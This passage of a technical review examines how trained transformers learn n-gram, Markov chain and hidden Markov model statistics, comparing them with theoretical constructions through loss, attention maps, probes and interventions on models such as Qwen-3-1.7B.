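For a sequence of 128 symbols, training adjusts only 129 numbers. The assumption about the feed-forward part is harmless at order 1, because the code for the query is the current symbol, which is already in the residual stream. At higher orders, the assumption would leave out the hardest part of the construction, which is rebuilding the code. Ekbote and colleagues add a perturbative analysis of their two-head network for any order, but do not work out the full learning dynamics at higher orders.

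If a network has several heads that each have to fetch a different symbol but all start out alike, something has to make them specialise. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* shows in experiments that this happens, but doesn't prove it.

### Learning a stored n-gram model

To learn a stored model, a network has to get the model's probabilities from the training text instead of the current sequence. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* tests this on random n-gram models. For each one, it trains GPT-2-style transformers on 50,000 strings averaging about 40 symbols. It then measures the KL divergence from the true model, which is the average extra log loss per string. A perfect match scores zero, and slightly negative results are estimation errors.

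In an arbitrary table, each history has its own independently drawn probabilities. The best smoothed counts beat the best transformers on all four of these tables:

| Order and alphabet | Full-length histories | Smoothed counts | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4, 8 symbols | 512 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| n = 4, 16 symbols | 4,096 | 1.86 | 10.98 |
| n = 6, 8 symbols | 32,768 | 3.04 | 67.06 |
| n = 6, 16 symbols | 1,048,576 | 50.35 | 86.38 |

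These results don't directly test whether gradient descent finds the construction of Svete and Cotterell, which needs one neuron per history. The transformers had a hidden size of 512, so only the smallest table would roughly fit in one layer. On that table, the transformers did almost as well as counting. The third table has about 229,000 free probabilities and the networks had at least 500,000 parameters, so the bound of Madden and colleagues doesn't rule out a better solution, but the experiment doesn't show whether one exists for this architecture. On the largest table, there is too little data even for counting, because each history has only about two training symbols.

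Transformers did much better on tables in which similar histories have similar continuations. For n = 12 and 256 symbols, the divergence was 34.0 for the best transformer and 89.9 for smoothed counts. A neural n-gram model, which reads a fixed window of recent symbols, reached 11.2. Counting still did slightly better than transformers on the simplest tables of this kind, with a divergence of 2.11 against 2.43 for n = 4 and 64 symbols, for example.

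Transformers also did better with sparse attention (sparsemax) than with softmax in all nine combinations of n and alphabet size that the paper compares. In the largest case, the divergence was 34.0 instead of 47.8. This fits the theory, in which heads give irrelevant positions no weight, but it doesn't show that the trained heads fetch the same symbols as the constructed ones.

### Learning hidden Markov models

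Hu and colleagues compared transformers of one to seven layers with a single-layer recurrent network on HMMs and related models. They fixed one random instance of each model and generated five million training sequences of length 120. The recurrent network learned faster on every task, and its final error was at least as low as that of any transformer. Its error stayed below 0.05 over the full sequence on every task, which was not true of most shallow transformers.

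How many layers the transformers needed depended on the model:

| Model | Result for transformers |
|---|---|
| Random HMMs and linear systems with Gaussian noise | A fixed number of layers was enough |
| Products of random matrices and cyclic automata, with the correct state given in training | The length they could handle grew roughly exponentially with depth |
| A cyclic automaton that rarely reveals its state | Up to seven layers failed, even on short sequences |

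The middle row agrees with the doubling construction, in which L layers cover 2ᴸ steps, with one clear exception. Seven layers should be enough for 128 matrices if the layers are wide enough, but the trained seven-layer transformer handled fewer than 26. Changing the curriculum and training for longer didn't fix this, and Hu and colleagues suspect that training on this task converges slowly. Their reported lengths are the best of four runs, so a typical run may do worse.

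The automaton in the last row is hard to learn because the training signal is sparse. Most of its symbols are random moves, which a network can't predict. Occasionally a special symbol appears, followed by the current state. A network can predict that state only if it has tracked all the moves before it, but it gets no feedback on its tracking in between. The recurrent network learned this task, so the data contained enough information to learn it.

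Two changes to the training procedure helped on the other tasks. One was to begin with sequences of length 2ᴸ and double the length in stages. The other, called *block chain-of-thought*, feeds the network's output back as input every few steps. Three- and four-layer transformers, which otherwise failed well before step 60, became accurate at that length with blocks of 8 or 12. By Hu and colleagues' formula, blocks of 8 take about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training at length 60. Block chain-of-thought requires correct states in the training data, so it doesn't help with the hard automaton.

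### Training data that favour a shortcut

Training data can also determine whether a network learns an algorithm at all. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to decide which nodes of a graph have a path between them. The input is the graph's adjacency matrix A, with 1s on the diagonal. An entry of A³ is positive if a path of at most three steps connects the two corresponding nodes. An attention layer can compute A³ because it multiplies queries by keys and the result by values. A second layer can cube that result to give A⁹, and L layers can detect paths of up to 3ᴸ steps.

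Ye and colleagues prove that this limit is exact for a simplified transformer with nonnegative weights. They also trained standard two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs. The trained transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but almost always failed on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though the longest path in such a chain has nine steps, which is within the two-layer limit. In their account, the networks had learned a shortcut, guessing that two nodes are connected if both have many edges.

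The cause is training graphs with paths too long for the network. For two nodes ten steps apart, the correct answer is yes, but A⁹ has a zero in that entry. The shortcut can correct this error, which the algorithm can't do. For the simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues prove that the gradient strengthens the shortcut when such pairs are common and suppresses it when the graphs' paths are short enough for the network. When they removed the graphs with longer paths from the training data, both simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm.

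The Markov chain experiments show less about the effect of training data. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data and don't study how well a trained model performs on a different distribution of chains. A second theorem in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* partly fills this gap by showing that the trained network also predicts well on chains unlike those in training, provided that none of their transition probabilities is too small.

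### Sequences longer than those in training

The convergence proofs use the same sequence length T for training and testing. If the first layer has a separate score for every pair of positions, a longer test sequence contains pairs whose scores training never updated. If it instead has one score per lag, the learned scores also apply at later positions, but the scores for lags greater than T keep their initial values.

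A rough calculation shows how far a trained previous-token head could work. Suppose that training gives lag 1 a weight of 1 − 1/T, in line with the theorem, and that all other lags have about the same score, including those that never occurred in training. Lag 1 then has about T² times the weight of any other lag. In a sequence of N symbols, its share is about

T² / (T² + N)

When trained on sequences of 1,000 symbols, the head still gives lag 1 half its weight on sequences of a million symbols. Raising that share to 99% requires training sequences of about 10,000 symbols. The necessary training length grows only as the square root of the test length, and further training could reduce the necessary length by raising the score of lag 1. A position bias that falls steadily with distance avoids the problem.

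The second layer of an order-1 estimator is less sensitive to length, except when the current symbol has rarely occurred before.

Training on longer inputs can't make up for having too few layers. In graph connectivity, the two-layer networks covered by Ye and colleagues' theorem can't handle every ten-step path, whatever their training data. Training on too many graphs with such paths favours the shortcut even on shorter paths.

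## Whether trained transformers compute the same thing inside

The graph networks that guessed from the number of edges did almost perfectly on familiar graphs, but with a different algorithm from the constructed one. Good predictions alone therefore don't show that a trained network works like a construction. Researchers compare the two at several levels:

| What matches | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
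|---|---|---|
| Loss | Strategies with a higher loss | Different predictions with the same average error |
| Predictions | Algorithms with other outputs on the tested inputs | Different algorithms with the same outputs |
| Attention patterns | Algorithms that need symbols from other positions | What the heads copy, and whether later layers use it |
| Internal variables found by probes | Networks from which that probe cannot read the variable | Whether the network uses the variable |
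| Effects of interventions | Variables that don't affect the output | How the network computes the variable |

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a variable, such as a count or a belief state, from the residual stream. An *intervention* changes something inside the network to test whether the output changes as the construction predicts.

Loss is the weakest evidence because it is an average. If a and b are equally likely to come next, predicting a with probability 0.6 gives the same expected loss as predicting it with probability 0.4.

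Interventions give the strongest evidence on whether a trained transformer computes the same thing as the constructed one. On the sequence `abacaba`, the order-1 estimator predicts `b` or `c`. If we replace the last position's query with the query for `b`, the constructed network attends to the symbols that followed each `b` and predicts `a` with probability 1. A trained network that responds the same way probably uses its query as the constructed network does.

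### Many weights for one function

Von Oswald and colleagues could compare weights directly for a single regression layer, but such comparisons rarely work because different weights can produce the same attention scores. A score depends only on the dot product of a query and a key, so we can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and undo its effect in the keys. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have the dot product 5. Doubling the first entry of the query and halving that of the key gives (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), whose dot product is also 5. For a head with queries of length 64 and no rotary encoding, this matrix alone has 4,096 entries that can vary without changing the scores.

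Different algorithms can also compute the same function. Three constructions for the conditional 3-gram attend to quite different positions before the final comparison:

| Construction | Attention before the last layer |
|---|---|
| Three heads in one layer | One head each for lags 1, 2 and 3 |
| Doubling window | Lag 1 in layer 1, lag 2 in layer 2 |
| Packed code | One head with weights of 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69 on lags 1, 2 and 3 |

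### How close predictions come to the optimum

*Learning Source Structure* compares trained transformers with the best possible predictor for their training data. This predictor is given how the sources were drawn, but not the probabilities behind the current sequence. On sequences like those in training, the transformer's extra loss over this predictor equals the average KL divergence between their predictions, so a transformer that matches the predictor's loss also matches its predictions. If the extra loss is 0.01 bits, the average *total variation distance* (half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities) is at most about 0.06.

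In one experiment, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values from two independent Markov chains. The table that assigns symbols to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network has to work out which symbols belong together. The following figures give the extra loss after 1,024 symbols, relative to a predictor that knows the true probabilities:

| Predictor | Extra loss in bits |
|---|---|
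| Add-one counts that ignore the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Best possible predictor | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks did slightly worse than ordinary counting, which the two-layer construction with a start token can do. The eight-layer networks must have used the pairs, because no predictor that ignores them could do as well.

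Tests on unfamiliar data are more demanding because equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal predictions there. In another experiment, all training sequences used the same table, and the test shuffled the table's 64 symbols. A predictor that counts transitions between single symbols would eventually adapt, but one that keeps looking for two independent chains never can. For one type of chain, the theoretical permanent extra loss from failing to adapt is 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the best predictor for the original data had an extra loss of 2.299 bits, and the transformer had 2.309.

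The transformers also matched a prediction about sources that change partway through. Replacing both chains after 256 symbols should increase the loss by 0.345 bits, twice as much as replacing one, and the measured increase was 0.350 bits. These results are strong evidence that the networks learned to assume two chains, but they don't show how the networks store or combine the counts.

### Matching the entropy of a belief

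In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested transformers on hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model and began with a header that gave that model's transition and emission probabilities. The transformer therefore only had to track the hidden state, not estimate the probabilities.

Their main measure is the difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact one. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, and for five outcomes it is at most 2.32 bits. They trained on sequences of 20 observations and tested on longer ones. They also trained a version without attention in its top two layers:

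| Average entropy error in bits | Length 20 | Length 30 | Length 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.029 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.56 | 1.79 |

Both networks are nearly exact at the training length of 20, but they behave completely differently at length 50. The close match at length 20 therefore doesn't show which algorithm a network has learned.

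The full network's error rises smoothly after position 20. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. The smooth rise is evidence against a calculation tied entirely to the first 20 positions. But the network's error grew almost 400-fold, while the exact forward algorithm's error doesn't grow with length, apart from rounding.

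Matching entropy is also weaker than matching the distribution. The predictions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) have the same entropy, but their total variation distance is 0.6. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions and reported an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018. These two numbers can't both be right, because a KL divergence that small limits the total variation distance to about 0.007. Either distance would still be a close match.

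A separate comparison of architectures lists an error of 0.049 bits for a transformer on the same task, about 650 times the error for length 20. Agarwal and colleagues say the lower error comes from a network optimised for the task and the higher one from a "smaller" network matched in size to the other architectures. Yet they report 2.68 million parameters for the optimised network and 2.7 million for the smaller one. The optimised network was probably much larger than stated, because the dimensions they list for it (nine layers, vectors of length 256 and feed-forward layers of width 1,024) give about 7.1 million weights.

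The evidence from inside the network is less convincing. Agarwal and colleagues report that keys in the first layer are closer to orthogonal than random vectors, which would help a head tell hypotheses apart. For the hidden Markov task, the average absolute cosine between keys was 0.061, compared with 0.079 for their random vectors. But 256-dimensional random vectors should average about 0.050, which would make the trained keys slightly less orthogonal than random vectors.

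### What attention maps show

For Markov chains, some trained attention maps closely resemble those in the constructions. Rajaraman and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only network on chains of order 1 and averaged its attention over 100 sequences. At almost every position, the first layer attended only to the previous symbol, as the previous-token head does in the two-layer estimator. This pattern hardly varied between sequences.

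The network may also have learned to look back one position through training, without much help from the architecture. The text describes relative position encodings, but the parameter list for the experiments includes a GPT-2 table of absolute positions. If the network used that table, it had to learn to look back by one separately at each position.

For orders 2 and 3, attention in some first-layer heads varied with the symbols. Rajaraman and colleagues suspect that training hadn't finished, because the weights can keep changing after the loss has levelled off. Their lower bound for attention-only networks assumes that early layers attend by position alone, and the attention maps support it best for order 1.

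Ekbote and colleagues show the attention maps of a two-layer network with one head per layer, trained on Markov chains of order 3. In the first layer, the attention weight rises from lag 1 to lag 3 and is zero beyond that. The second layer attends mostly to positions whose preceding symbols match the current history.

The rising weights help distinguish the packed code, which predicts them, from heads that each fetch one symbol, which would give separate peaks. Falling weights would record the order of the symbols just as well but make it harder for the feed-forward layer to rebuild the code. The map doesn't show whether that layer rebuilds the code, or whether the weights triple with each lag as in the construction.

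### Learning a small language in context

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined several kinds of evidence on a harder task. Each input contains 10 to 20 strings from a randomly generated automaton with 4 to 12 states, and the network has to infer from these strings which symbols can come next. Such an automaton is equivalent to a hidden Markov model, so a network could infer the states or count which symbols followed similar histories.

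In an eight-layer network with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous symbol. Together, these two heads can supply each position with the two symbols before it. The head in layer 5 attended to symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, as an induction head of order 2 does. The layer 5 head did not favour symbols produced from the same state of the automaton.

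Probes supported the counting explanation. They recovered the frequencies of pairs and triples more accurately from transformers than from other architectures, but they did not recover raw counts more accurately. Attention would produce this difference because it averages instead of adding. The probes could also predict fairly well whether two positions had the same automaton state, although there was no evidence in the attention map that the network used states. A probe may be able to infer the state from recent symbols.

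Akyürek and colleagues then compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of other methods over the first 100 symbols:

| Compared with | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Reweighted n-gram counts | 0.16 |
| 3-gram counts | 0.21 |
| Hidden Markov model fitted to the input | 0.31 |
| True distribution | 0.36 |

The 3-gram counts condition on the previous two symbols. The reweighted version feeds the frequencies for histories of zero, one and two symbols into a small neural network, which learns how to combine them. A two-layer transformer was closer to the 2-gram counts (a distance of 0.20) than to the 3-gram counts (0.25).

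The ranking favours counting over fitting a hidden Markov model, but a distance of 0.16 is still considerable. The comparison is also uneven, because the fitted model learns only from the current input, while the transformer and the reweighting network were both trained on many automata. These two may resemble each other partly because both learned what typical automata are like. The layer-5 attention map is better evidence for counting, since nothing in the training objective requires a head to match pairs of symbols. Intervening on that head could test whether the predictions depend on it.

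### A hidden Markov model in one layer

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a single hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. One layer with one head and vectors of length 64 was enough. The head attended mainly to the last six symbols.

They then fitted the best predictor that sums a separate contribution from each of the last eight symbols. They used a linear probe to relate the residual stream after attention to these symbols. Combining the probe with the fitted predictor gave output weights nearly the same as the trained network's. The constrained belief update for hidden Markov models has a similar additive form.

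However, an additive predictor doesn't explain the whole network. Dai and colleagues also compared the final predictions with a full table with an entry for every possible window. The predictions had a cosine similarity of about 1.0 with the table, while their similarity with the additive predictor fell to 0.97 for longer windows. Before the feed-forward layer, the additive predictor fitted better. This division between attention and the feed-forward layer resembles the stored n-gram construction.

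Dai and colleagues point out that their network needs one layer, while theoretical constructions need a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The trained network has an easier task, however. It only has to approximate one model in which older symbols soon stop mattering, and a single layer can store a predictor that uses only recent symbols. The constructions either handle every hidden Markov model, including those in which old symbols keep mattering, or estimate an unknown model in context.

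Changing the data gave mixed support for this account. When symbols revealed less about the state, the attention window lengthened, as belief tracking requires. It also lengthened when the transitions became more random, which Dai and colleagues attribute to slower forgetting. By their own measure, though, more random transitions mean faster forgetting, so the window should have shortened.

### Interventions in a pretrained model

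Dai and colleagues also tested 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained on this task. They prompted the language models with sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. As the sequences got longer, most predictions approached those of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. No single algorithm matched the language models in every setting. The comparison did rule out Baum–Welch, the standard method for fitting a hidden Markov model, because it predicts well after far fewer symbols than the language models need.

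Researchers reduced Qwen-3-1.7B's residual stream to its main directions of variation and trained linear probes on these. They then ran the model on one sequence and replaced part of its residual stream at the last position with values from another sequence. If the model uses the information in that part, its prediction should move towards its prediction for the other sequence.

The results differed between two kinds of hidden Markov model:

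| | State changes slowly, symbols are noisy | State changes fast, symbols are informative |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the pair frequencies? | Yes | Yes |
| Does replacing them change the prediction? | Hardly | Yes, nearly as much as replacing the exact belief |

In the first case, one recent symbol gives little information about the state, so pair frequencies predict the next symbol poorly. A probe can still find these frequencies, but Qwen doesn't rely on them.

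The effect of replacing a vector also depended on the layer. For the slow, noisy models, probes could read the exact belief from the first three layers, but replacing the entire vector at the last position in those layers didn't redirect the prediction. Later attention layers may rebuild the belief, since they can still read the original sequence from the other positions. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, probes found the belief, but even replacing the entire vector didn't redirect the output. OLMo also predicted these sequences poorly.

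The most effective replacement in Qwen across both cases came from a linear predictor based on the last four symbols. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn finite-window approximations, similar to those found by gradient descent, instead of optimal recursive inference. The interventions don't fully establish this, because the variable replaced for the linear predictor is its score for each next symbol, which is already a prediction. A successful replacement shows that Qwen's later layers carry a similar prediction, but not that Qwen fitted a linear model to obtain it. Probes could also read the fitted coefficients, which would be more direct evidence if changing them had a predictable effect on the output.

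### N-gram rules and induction heads in language models

Researchers can compare a model's predictions on ordinary text with n-gram counts, even though the process that generated the text is unknown. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen compared a transformer's predictions with those of rules based on n-gram counts from the training text. One of the rules agreed with the transformer on the most likely next token in 79% of cases for simple children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia.

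These figures are upper estimates of how much the rules explain, because for each context Nguyen chose the rule that came closest to the transformer's prediction. A fixed n-gram model could not choose rules this way. A rule and the transformer can also agree on the top token while their probabilities differ widely. The models were small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to today's language models.

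Counts within the prompt matter too. Akyürek and colleagues took models with 340 million parameters and added fixed heads that attend exactly to positions with a matching history. This lowered perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7%. The improvement shows that exact matching is useful for text and suggests that the original models didn't already do it perfectly.

Disabling heads tests more directly whether trained models depend on matching. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova disabled a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near chance. On language tasks, the models lost much of the benefit of examples in the prompt.

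Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reached a different conclusion about learning from examples in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They compared induction heads in 12 language models with *function vector heads*, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. Disabling the function vector heads impaired learning from examples more than disabling the induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many of the function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

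The two results are compatible if some heads do both jobs, because disabling a head removes everything it does. For the same reason, neither experiment shows that induction heads compute the conditional k-gram. Showing this would require testing whether a head gives equal weight to all matching positions, and whether changing the symbols at those positions shifts the predicted probabilities in proportion to the counts.
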